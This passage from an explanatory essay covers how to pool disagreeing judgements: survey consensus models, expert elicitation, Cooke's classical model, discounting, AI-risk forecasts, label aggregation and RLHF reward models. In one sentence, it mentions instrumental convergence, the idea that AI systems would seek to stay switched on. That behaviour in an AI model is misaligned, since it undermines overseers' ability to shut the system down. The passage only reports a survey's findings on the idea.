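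They found four camps, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. For each of five groups of questions, the table shows the question on which the camps' answer keys differed most. A value near 0 is the most negative answer and a value near 1 the most positive.

| Question | Camp of 218 | Camp of 1,217 | Camp of 504 | Camp of 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about less personal interaction | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
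| Benefit of smarter technology | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Automating manufacturing jobs | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Trust in universities to set standards | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| AI's part in threats to democracy | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The automation of manufacturing jobs was the most divisive item in the survey. Age, gender and location explained little about which camp people were in. People who worked in government, earned over $100,000 or were not Christian leaned slightly towards negative views.

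Even the smallest camp has 8% of the sample, so these are not the tiny camps that the proofs describe. The more serious doubt is about what separates the camps, which come in the same order on all five questions. They may differ in how much they like AI in general, or in how they fill in questionnaires. The two smallest camps have keys close to the ends of the scale, as if their members had ticked the first or the last option nearly every time. The model can't distinguish a belief from a habit of answering that a whole camp shares.

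The log-odds conversion may make this worse. Four evenly spaced options become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and since 0 and 1 have no finite log-odds, the analyst has to move them inwards. Anders and colleagues used 0.001 and 0.999 for their sliders. On a four-point scale, the options would then fall at −6.9, −0.7, 0.7 and 6.9, so the step from the lowest option to the next would be more than four times as large as the step between the middle two. Someone who ticks "very" would be so far from someone who ticks "somewhat" that the model could put them in separate camps.

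A habit of ticking high probably isn't the whole explanation. The camp of 504 is fairly positive on the five questions in the table, but it shares the two more negative camps' strong concern about the lack of transparency in AI decisions. The habit wouldn't produce this combination. A better test would be to word some questions so that people who like AI have to tick the low end, and see whether the same camps appear.

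### Groups or convenient summaries

All of these models put each person in exactly one camp. Gürkan and Suchow admit that cultures don't work this way, since people belong to several, follow different norms in different settings, and change over time. The models do give each person a probability of belonging to each camp, but a 60% probability for one and 40% for another expresses uncertainty about which of the two keys the person holds, not a mixture of the two.

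The health survey shows how this can mislead. Much of the difference between its camps comes from whether people want to avoid genetically modified food and whether they approve of animal products. Someone who avoids animal products but doesn't object to genetically modified food fits none of the three camps, yet the model still assigns them to the nearest one. If people held these two attitudes in any combination, a model with two continuous scales would describe them better than one with three camps. Gürkan and Suchow compared several camps with one, but not with gradual differences between people, so the better predictions from several camps don't show that people fall into distinct groups.

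*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) mentions a case where counting groups makes sense. When an electrode picks up signals from several neurons, there is a true number of neurons, even if the shape of each one's signal is unclear. In other applications, according to the paper, the "true" number of groups is meaningless. A survey could be of either kind. Members of two churches who learned different doctrines are two groups, but people who vary in how anxious they are about their health may not form groups at all.

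Evidence from outside the questionnaire would help to tell these apart. If a camp is a culture in the anthropologists' sense, its members should have learned their answers from each other or from a common source. Researchers could ask people where they get their health advice, or interview them again a year later with different questions to see whether the same people still agree. Anders and colleagues asked their respondents how concerned they were about healthy living, and the three camps' medians were 80%, 93% and 86%. This fits the description of the camp of 14 as the most health-conscious, but these figures also come from the same people's ratings, and that camp included some of those with the strongest tendency to favour one side of the scale.

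Gürkan and Suchow take the weak link between camps and demographics as a sign that people now pick up their views from social media and other networks that cut across age and place. That is possible, but camps that existed only in the model would also be unrelated to demographics. The weak link does suggest that demographic categories are a poor substitute for looking at the answers. Pothugunta and Lalor, for example, used ethnic mix to label countries as single-culture or multi-culture, but fitted one answer key to each country, even the multi-culture ones.

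## Should experts who hold rival models be combined at all?

The surveys about health and AI left it unclear whether their respondents formed real camps. This is often clearer in expert panels, because experts can explain the theories behind their answers, and those theories may contradict each other. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments*, argues that analysts should be most reluctant to combine judgements when the underlying theories conflict.

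### Counting experts

Keith objects to treating the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is right. If 60 of 100 voters in a random sample support a candidate, 60% is a good estimate of the candidate's support, because support consists of voters' opinions. The state of the bridge's foundations does not consist of builders' opinions, so the fact that six of the ten builders think only the deck needs work does not give that view a 60% probability of being right. The share also depends on whom the organiser invited. Adding four specialists who share the pessimists' view would turn a 6–4 majority against the pessimists into an 8–6 majority for them, though nobody would have learned anything new about the bridge.

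Keith also holds that one may average experts' estimates of a parameter but not their models. If two engineers agree that a deck fails once rust has eaten a third of the steel, but one puts the rate at 1% a year and the other at 2%, then a rate of 1.5% makes sense and could easily be right. Asha and Bram, the engineers who disagreed about whether the bridge would close, have no such quantity in common, because no mechanism lies halfway between a worn deck and sinking piers.

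The 45.5% from their linear pool would still be correct if each model were equally likely to be right. Keith objects that we can't infer how likely each model is from the number of experts who hold it, and that in most cases we can't find out any other way.

Keith concludes that difficulty in combining experts should serve as a "warning flag" that the analyst needs a different kind of analysis, not a better formula. He complains that studies of climate policy too often proceed as if for a benevolent world dictator who wants one cost-benefit calculation. Such a calculation runs from emissions through to damages, and the analyst has to combine opinions to settle every disputed step. The real audience and the climate problem are both more varied. Keith thinks less ambitious analyses would give more robust results and depend less on combined opinion.

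### Twelve climate scientists and one ocean current

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has spent decades eliciting judgements from experts, thinks it is generally better to display the range of their judgements than to combine them. If the experts use very different models of the science, he warns, the combined distribution may not adequately represent anyone's judgement. He gives this advice in a talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, which draws on his 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*.

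His best example concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Theory and some simulations suggest that it may have a second stable state in which it is switched off. For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007), Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues, including Morgan and Keith, interviewed 12 leading climate scientists in 2004. The interviews generally lasted five to seven hours and followed a 60-page protocol that took two years to develop.

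The scientists agreed on a good deal. All of them expected the circulation to weaken as greenhouse gases increase. But when the interviewers asked for the probability that a collapse would happen, or become inevitable, by 2100, three of the 11 who answered called it impossible. The other eight gave probabilities above zero that rose with the amount of warming:

| Warming by 2100 | Answers from the 11 experts |
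|---|---|
| 2°C | four at 5% or more |
| 4°C | three at 40% or more |
| 6°C | six at 10% or more, four of them at 50% or more, and two of those at 90% |

From these counts, the median for 6°C is the sixth-highest answer, which lies between 10% and 50%. The linear pool would be at least 27% even if everyone had given the lowest figure the counts allow. Neither number would describe well a group in which three people rule out a collapse and two are almost certain of it. Either would also be a poor basis for planning, since the scientists' best estimates of the cooling after a collapse, in the worst-affected region, ranged from 1 to 9°C.

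The scientists also disagreed about what drives the circulation. Most ranked heat exchange at the surface and small-scale mixing in the deep ocean among the most important processes. One ranked wind-driven upwelling in the Southern Ocean first, which the others did not consider central. He was also one of the three who thought a collapse impossible. Zickfeld and colleagues expected views about the circulation's future to follow from views about its drivers in this way.

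They chose the 12 to cover the main schools of thought rather than drawing a random sample, so the number of experts holding each view reflects the organisers' idea of balance. "The route to scientific truth is not a matter of voting", they write, and one of the outliers may be right while those in close agreement are all wrong. They still combined some answers where they thought it helped the discussion, such as the rankings of the physical processes.

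Morgan's interviews also suggest that this sort of disagreement doesn't come mainly from ignorance of each other's evidence. He usually takes along a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with another group's work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten that work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows about it but discounts it, for instance because they doubt how the group calibrates its instruments. Giving such experts more information will not make them agree, and averaging their answers treats a considered rejection of evidence as noise.

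Morgan is firmest about inputs to a non-linear model, where he says one should definitely not combine the experts' distributions. Suppose two hydrologists assess a dam. One expects a peak flood of 100 cubic metres a second and a spillway capacity of 120. The other expects a flood of 60 and a capacity of 80. If an analyst pools the floods and capacities separately and draws one of each at random, a quarter of the runs will pair a flood of 100 with a capacity of 80. The model then gives a 25% chance of overflow, which both experts consider impossible. This happens because separate pooling splits up each expert's set of beliefs. If the experts disagreed only about the flood, running the model on the linear pool would give the same answer as running it for each expert and averaging the results.

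Morgan credits John Evans and colleagues with a middle way. In a study of cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, they asked experts how likely each of several biological models was to be correct. Each expert's distribution then allows for being wrong about the mechanism. Bram might be 80% sure of his model, while Asha gives it 10%. The council still wouldn't know who is right, but much of the disagreement would be reduced to one probability, and Bram and Asha could discuss which measurement would change it.

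Consensus reports tend to hide such disagreements. Morgan's later slides, *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, observe that the consensus judgements of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are often narrower than those of individual researchers. He recommends questioning each member of an author team separately before they start writing a joint statement. The Zurich students' estimates also narrowed after they had seen each other's answers. Wording can hide disagreement too. When members of a scientific committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they thought it could cover varied by a factor of about 10,000.

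### Why decision makers want one distribution

One argument for combining rival experts is that the model or decision that uses their judgements often requires a single probability distribution, as Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation*. An engineer who sizes a flood barrier has to choose one height, and that choice will imply some weighting of the experts even if nobody writes it down. On this view, refusing to combine experts leaves the weighting to whoever reads the report.

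Roger Cooke proposes setting the weights by a public rule and then testing the result. His *classical model*, first proposed in 1988, is a linear pool that weights experts by how well they answer questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key procedure for decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat from 1995 to 2018, and list uses in public health, aviation safety and earthquake protection.

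The calibration questions come from the experts' own field. Good ones ask about figures in a report that will appear shortly after the interviews. General knowledge questions are unsuitable because experts answer them no better than anyone else, and their scores on them don't predict how well they judge their own subject. For every question, real or calibration, each expert gives a 5% point, a median and a 95% point. The expert is then making a testable claim that the truth will fall outside the range between the 5% and 95% points one time in ten.

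### The two scores

The *statistical accuracy* score measures how well that claim holds up. Suppose the truth falls outside an expert's 90% range on three of ten calibration questions. An expert whose ranges are sound would miss three or more about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more about 0.2%.

The full score also considers on which side the truth falls. The expert's three figures cut the scale into four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities $p=(0.05,\,0.45,\,0.45,\,0.05)$. If $s_k$ is the share of the $N$ true values that actually fell into interval $k$, the analyst calculates

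$$2N\sum_k s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

which is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The score is the probability that a sound expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution (with three degrees of freedom here). It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, the true values fall into the four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, which gives a score of 0.68. For the second, they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, which gives a score of 0.0018 because this expert's ranges are much too narrow.

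The *information* score is higher for narrower ranges. It measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat background that covers all the experts' answers, plus a margin of 10% on either side. An expert who says that 5% to 10% of a population has been exposed to a hazard is more informative than one who says 3% to 90%. Doubling the score roughly corresponds to halving the range's width.

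An expert's weight is the product of their statistical accuracy and information scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. Accuracy dominates the product, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy scores differ by many powers of ten. If the overconfident expert in the example is three times as informative as the other, the other still gets about 126 times the weight. Cooke designed the weights this way so that experts can't make up for being wrong by being precise. The cut-off is also there so that, over many questions, experts do best by stating what they really believe.

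Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, does not claim that any of this follows from probability theory. He compares it to bicycle design, which obeys Newton's laws but cannot be derived from them.

### Does weighting beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke's main example is a study of the damage done by invasive species that ships brought into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water use, and their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. An equal-weight pool scored 0.044, while the performance-weighted pool, which gave weight to only two of the nine, scored 0.93. The medians of the two pools were similar, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider. The performance-weighted estimate of the yearly loss was about $138 million.

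That study was not unusual. Across 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of roughly 320 established specialists had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Colson and Cooke cite studies in which reputation, measured by experts' rankings of each other or by citation-based weights, was not a good guide to performance.

In Cooke's newer collection of 58 panels, the weighted pool had the higher combined score in 53 and the higher statistical accuracy in 45. These comparisons use the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours the weighted pool. Cooke regards them only as a first test that the method must pass before harder tests are worthwhile.

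A harder test sets the weights on some of the calibration questions and scores the pools on the rest. Cooke reports that the weighted and equal pools still differed, and that the probability of such a gap arising by chance alone was about one in five million. Another test checks whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. It shuffles the answers among each panel's experts 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between them, and compares the real panel with the shuffled ones. If the experts differed only in luck, the real panels' average accuracy would fall on average at the 50th percentile of the shuffled versions, but it fell at about the 76th. Depending on the measure, the experts may still have been equally good in between a fifth and a quarter of the panels.

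Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, are sympathetic to the method but acknowledge that part of the field considers it inappropriate. They also note that equal weights often do well when only a central estimate is needed, and that the advantage of unequal weights is in the ranges. This fits the Great Lakes study, where the medians barely changed.

Ten calibration questions are also few. On average, only half a true value should fall in each of a well-calibrated expert's outer intervals, and Cooke concedes that so short a test can detect only large differences between experts. He replies that the differences within panels are usually large.

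The deeper assumption is that experts who do well on the calibration questions will do well on the real question. Hanea and Nane call this a main assumption of the model and recommend asking both kinds of question in exactly the same format, because skill may not transfer. They mention two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

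The assumption that experts who do well on calibration questions will also do well on the target question is especially shaky when they hold rival models. All the evidence in favour of weighting comes from questions whose answers could be checked, and calibration questions can separate two theories only if the theories predict different answers to them. Two oceanographers may agree about next year's measurements of the Atlantic current and disagree about whether it has a tipping point. Ten questions about next year would be useful for judging whose uncertainty ranges are better calibrated, but would provide very little evidence about the tipping point. If the theories did make different predictions about next year, the classical model would move weight towards the better predictor, as Raiffa's formula does.

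In practice, the method also blends experts' judgements less than its formula suggests. In 13 of the 33 panels, the version that adjusts weights question by question gave all the weight to one expert, because adding anyone else diluted the result. Keith's complaint about averaging models doesn't apply in those cases, since the pool contains only one person's model. But a single school of thought can then determine the panel's result on the basis of about ten questions. Cooke notes that the study's results still include the reasons of experts who received no weight, though these are useful only if the decision maker reads them.

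### When the spread is about values

Experts can disagree about values as well as mechanisms, and a pooling method that suits one kind of disagreement can work badly for the other. For example, economists use a discount rate to compare the cost of a sea wall today with the benefit of the flooding it prevents in a century. With continuous compounding, a benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $18,000 now at a rate of 4% a year, and about $368,000 at 1%.

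In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Martin Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what discount rate to use for projects against climate change. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3%. He converted each rate into the present value of a future dollar and averaged those values instead of the rates. Suppose half the economists say 1% and half say 7%. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents to the first group and a tenth of a cent to the second. The average is 18 cents, which is equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7%. For a dollar in ten years, the equivalent rate is 3.6%. The 7% group has less effect on the equivalent rate at longer horizons because it gives distant dollars almost no value.

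Weitzman fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the survey answers, which gives a rate for a date $t$ years ahead of

$$R(t)=\frac{\mu}{1+t\,\sigma^2/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average answer and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With 4% and 3%, the rate falls to 1.2% after a century.

Mark Freeman and Ben Groom (2015), in *Positively Gamma Discounting*, object that the right $\sigma$ depends on why the economists disagree. If they have different ethical views about future generations, more surveys won't shrink the spread, and Weitzman's treatment is reasonable. If they are forecasting future interest rates, each answer is a noisy estimate of the same quantity. The relevant $\sigma$ is then the much smaller uncertainty that remains after combining the estimates, and the discount rate falls much more slowly.

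Averaging 2,160 independent forecasts leaves a standard deviation of $3\%/\sqrt{2160}$, or about 0.06%. But economists read the same journals, so their errors probably correlate. If the correlation is 0.25, the standard deviation of the average is about 1.5%.

| Reading of the spread | Rate after 100 years | Value now of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of value | 1.2% | $123,000 |
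| Forecasting errors that correlate at 0.25 | 2.6% | $42,000 |
| Independent forecasting errors | 4.0% | $18,000 |

The same 2,160 answers can therefore justify a sea wall or rule it out. Weitzman asked economists to take all relevant considerations into account, so an answer of 2% could be a forecast, an ethical position or some of each, and the answers cannot be separated by type afterwards. Even if the differences are all ethical, averaging is a political choice to count each economist's ethics equally, and it isn't obvious why economists' ethics should decide the matter.

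In a later survey, *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Freeman and Groom, with Moritz Drupp and Frikk Nesje, asked experts about each component of the discount rate separately, and which range of rates they would accept. The median recommendation was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts were comfortable with it. Such acceptance is better evidence that a median represents a group than any property of the distribution of recommendations, but few surveys measure it.

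### Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

Forecasts of whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe have the features that worried Keith. The theories conflict, nobody can check the answer in time, and the published medians circulate widely.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, included 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. It therefore compared subject knowledge with the kind of track record that Cooke's method rewards. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg, Zachary Jacobs and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting Existential Risks* that the AI specialists' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters'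 was 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. The two groups' views on AI had hardly converged after months of discussion.

Each median describes the middle of its own group reasonably well, but a single median for all the participants would mostly reflect how many people the organisers had invited from each group.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions have since resolved, so they can serve as calibration questions. The institute's 2025 follow-up found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the specialists and the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. On overall accuracy, there is little reason to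 favour either group in a weighting scheme like Cooke's. Favouring the specialists because of the AI questions alone would be defensible, but one can expect fast AI progress without expecting human extinction.

Rosenberg, Karger, Avital Morris and colleagues (2024) then looked for the source of the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, they recruited 22 people from the two sides and had them search together for questions, resolvable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. Neither side moved much. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The linear pool of those two figures is 10%, which is half the concerned group's figure and more than 80 times the sceptics'. The geometric pool is 1.7%, which is about a twelfth of the concerned group's figure and 14 times the sceptics'.

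By the participants' own expectations, one of the best questions the researchers found would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. That suggests the sides hold rival models rather than lack shared facts. But when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sides were therefore much closer on whether AI will eventually do great damage than on whether it could end civilisation this century, and a pooled figure for 2100 hides both the agreement and the disagreement.

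*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI experts about arguments instead of probabilities. Their answers clustered into two viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. As with the consensus models, finding two clusters doesn't prove that there are two distinct groups. The experts also shared much common ground, with 78% agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from a difference in information, which discussion could reduce, although the two sides in *Roots of Disagreement* discussed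 the issue at length and kept their positions.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also began regularly questioning a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its first report covered 339 experts, of whom 119 worked in policy and think tanks, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The median of such a panel moves with the mix of fields, just as the builders' median moved with two people. The institute publishes the upper and lower quartiles beside the median, so readers can at least see how far apart the panel's more and less confident members are.

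## What goes wrong when a pooled answer is used as the correct one?

Readers who distrust a panel's median forecast can ignore it, but a pooled answer is harder to ignore once it becomes the *ground truth*, the answer used to score people or machines. Much of machine learning depends on such answers. To build a program that detects offensive comments, a company typically pays people to label thousands of comments, pools the labels for each comment into one, and uses the pooled labels to train and test the program. If the labellers fall into camps, the pooling rule determines which camp counts as right, and this affects every later score.

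### Majority votes and Dawid–Skene

The simplest rule, a majority vote, counts everyone equally, so two careless people can outvote a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers. They were working on patient records, which contain mistakes that nobody can check against the patient's true condition.

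Their method estimates a set of error rates for each labeller, such as how often that person calls a harmless comment offensive. It starts from a rough guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and then alternates two steps:

1. Treat the current labels as true. Work out how common each label is and how often each person gives each answer when a particular label is true.
2. For each item, work out how probable each label is, given the answers people gave and the error rates from step 1.

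In symbols, the second step is

$$P(\text{true label is }k)\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_m \theta_m(z_m\mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of label $k$, $z_m$ is the answer that person $m$ gave, and $\theta_m(z_m\mid k)$ is how often that person gives this answer when $k$ is true. The steps repeat until the results stop changing. The error rates do the same job as competence in cultural consensus theory, but they can also show that someone errs mostly in one direction.

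Later methods build on this one. GLAD adds a difficulty for each item, and MACE assumes that a labeller either gives the right answer or "spams", giving an answer unrelated to the item. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses all three, along with majority voting, as standard baselines. All of them assume that each item has one correct label.

Suppose five people label ten comments as offensive or harmless. All five agree that comments 1 to 3, which contain insults, are offensive and that comments 4 to 6 are harmless. Comments 7 to 10 are friendly but contain swearing. Three labellers don't mind swearing and call these harmless, while the other two call them offensive. Each labeller has judged correctly by their own camp's standards.

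A majority vote marks comments 1 to 3 as offensive and the other seven as harmless. The two labellers who object to swearing also flag four of those seven, so they score 60%, while the other three labellers score 100%. If we start Dawid–Skene from the majority labels, it estimates that the two always recognise an offensive comment but flag 57% of harmless ones. The second step leaves the labels unchanged, so the method stops. Treating the two labellers' answers as true would fit the data less well, because three people would then have high error rates instead of two.

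The estimated error rates also affect new comments. Most projects send each item to only a few people. Suppose another friendly comment with swearing goes to both members of the smaller camp and one member of the larger. A majority vote calls it offensive. Under Dawid–Skene, if we allow a 5% chance of a slip, the weight for "offensive" is $0.3\times0.95^2\times0.05\approx0.014$ and the weight for "harmless" is $0.7\times0.57^2\times0.95\approx0.216$, which gives a 94% probability that the comment is harmless. With majority voting, the smaller camp occasionally wins when chance sends an item to more of its members, but Dawid–Skene removes most of those wins.

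In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 labellers, split 80–20 into two camps, and 500 items that each received five labels. They varied how often the camps disagreed. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related models recovered the larger camp's labels accurately, but did worse on the smaller camp's labels as the camps disagreed more. MACE's estimates of each labeller's reliability had a correlation of only 0.58 with the true values. Ivey and colleagues warn that someone using these methods could mistake good labellers who disagree for bad ones.

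### Do two peaks show up in real labels?

The standard test case is natural language inference, where labellers read one sentence, assume it is true, and judge whether a second sentence follows. For example, "A woman is outside" follows from "A woman is on a beach". Engineers have used these judgements for years to test whether programs understand language, assuming that each pair of sentences has one correct label.

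Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that assumption. They took about 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They removed people whose ratings hardly correlated with anyone else's and adjusted for how each person used the slider. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a blend that could use as many curves as it needed. They then checked which model better predicted those ten ratings.

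For most pairs, the two models did equally well, so one label was a reasonable summary. Where they differed, the blend nearly always did better. In 20% of the pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. People disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

Checking against unseen ratings is a safeguard, because a second peak that came from a few odd answers would not predict new ones. But a single lopsided peak can also be fitted with an extra curve, and it is just as repeatable as two peaks. The study also looked at each pair separately and didn't check whether the people who thought swatting must be forceful also agreed with each other on other sentences, as members of a camp would.

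Raters disagreed more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context, which suggests that the disagreement doesn't come just from people imagining different situations. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking until they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, after which a large group decided that it didn't. Longer texts are also more tiring, which could explain some of the extra scatter, but not why two-peaked ratings also became more common when raters saw sentences instead of words.

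Researchers now call this legitimate disagreement *human label variation*. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide a label into the true answer, the item's difficulty, the labeller's lean and momentary noise. This is much like the equation for the ox, except that the truth belongs to the item being labelled. They add a fourth source of variation, lasting patterns in who agrees with whom. They also add a check on whether a task behaves as if everyone shares one truth or as if people have their own. In a dataset of inference judgements, they found evidence of all four.

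Disagreement is also common when people choose between chatbot replies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public datasets of such choices, in which people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely due to error. Even so, the major public datasets contain either one person's choice for each example or only a pooled label.

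### Carelessness and unclear instructions

Sceptics argue that apparent differences of view are bad data, produced when people click at random, misread the question or receive vague instructions. This is partly true. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes into uncertain meaning, incomplete guidelines and annotator behaviour. For example, "some students came" doesn't logically imply that not all of them did, but most people would take it that way in conversation, and a guideline could tell labellers which reading to use. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions light to get natural judgements, so stricter instructions might have removed some of their second peaks.

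*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who have to choose between two chatbot replies will choose one even if they have no preference, or only a weak one that the question itself created. On this view, we should find out whether a preference lies behind each answer, and how strong it is, before deciding how to pool the answers.

Asking the same person twice, as Marti and colleagues did, exposes momentary noise. Asking for reasons can also separate errors from real disagreement. The inference dataset that Chew and colleagues used includes labellers' explanations, so its makers could treat a label as an error if its reason was invalid and as variation if the reason was sound. This is slow, and most existing datasets contain no reasons.

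The usual shortcut is to remove people who often disagree with the rest. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested it on the only two suitable datasets they could find that still included the answers of known spammers. In one, 123 people (15% of them spammers) judged harmful language. In the other, 207 online workers (19% of them spammers) gave opinions about their work. The researchers scored people with MACE and two other methods and removed those with the lowest scores. On the workers' survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, the two better methods helped only while they removed fewer than 10% of people. Once more than about 5% of people were removed, every method moved the average answers further from those of the genuine respondents.

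The filters failed because they look for erratic answers. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always clicks "not offensive" often agrees with the majority, while a sincere person with an unusual view doesn't.

*ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging people by whether their own ratings are consistent. If someone rates one attack on an ethnic group as highly offensive and a harsher attack on the same group as inoffensive, those ratings are inconsistent whatever the person's politics. This test protects a consistent minority, but it misses spammers who always give the same answer. It would work better to combine it with a few questions on which no sincere person would choose the spammer's usual answer.

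### One preference score for everybody

Developers also pool people's choices when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a program called a reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. The standard formula for the chance that someone prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ is

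$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

where $u$ is the score. It allows for random error but assumes that everybody has the same underlying scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when people differ in ways that the data don't record.

Suppose people compare every pair of replies equally often, and write $p(a,c)$ for the share who choose $a$ over $c$. The best-fitting scores satisfy, for every reply $a$,

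$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(c)}}=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $a$ against the other replies, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, the scores rank replies by their average share of wins. This is the Borda count, a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the equation back to the mathematician Zermelo, but he and those who rediscovered it assumed that people's choices follow the formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the ranking holds even when choices don't follow the formula.

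For example, a user asks a chatbot whether it is rude to eat on a train, and 100 people compare three replies. Reply A says it's fine. Reply B says it's fine unless the food smells. Reply C makes the same point as B in three rambling paragraphs. Sixty people see nothing wrong with eating on trains and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40 dislike the habit and rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Learned score |
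|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although A would win a vote against either B or the third option 60–40. The learned scores predict that 58% of people will choose B over A, but only 40% do.

B wins only because its wins over C raise its average. Without C, the rambling reply, A would have come first. The camp of 60 can also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's average then falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, which leaves A ahead on 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who label data therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

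B can be defended as a compromise. It is nobody's last choice, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda count as favouring the compromise that no group strongly objects to over a reply with a narrow majority behind it. Many people would want a chatbot to answer like that. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) is less favourable. It lists the known failures of the Borda count, including cases where the method overrides what a majority wants, and warns that it can also smooth away rare but important preferences.

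The Borda count can fail a minority because it ignores how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant and 20% each gain 20 points, the average gain is 3.2 points, but four out of five comparisons go against mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The learned scores do rank replies by average benefit in the "truth plus noise" case, where the differences between people are the same random noise for every reply.

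### Keeping the disagreement in the model

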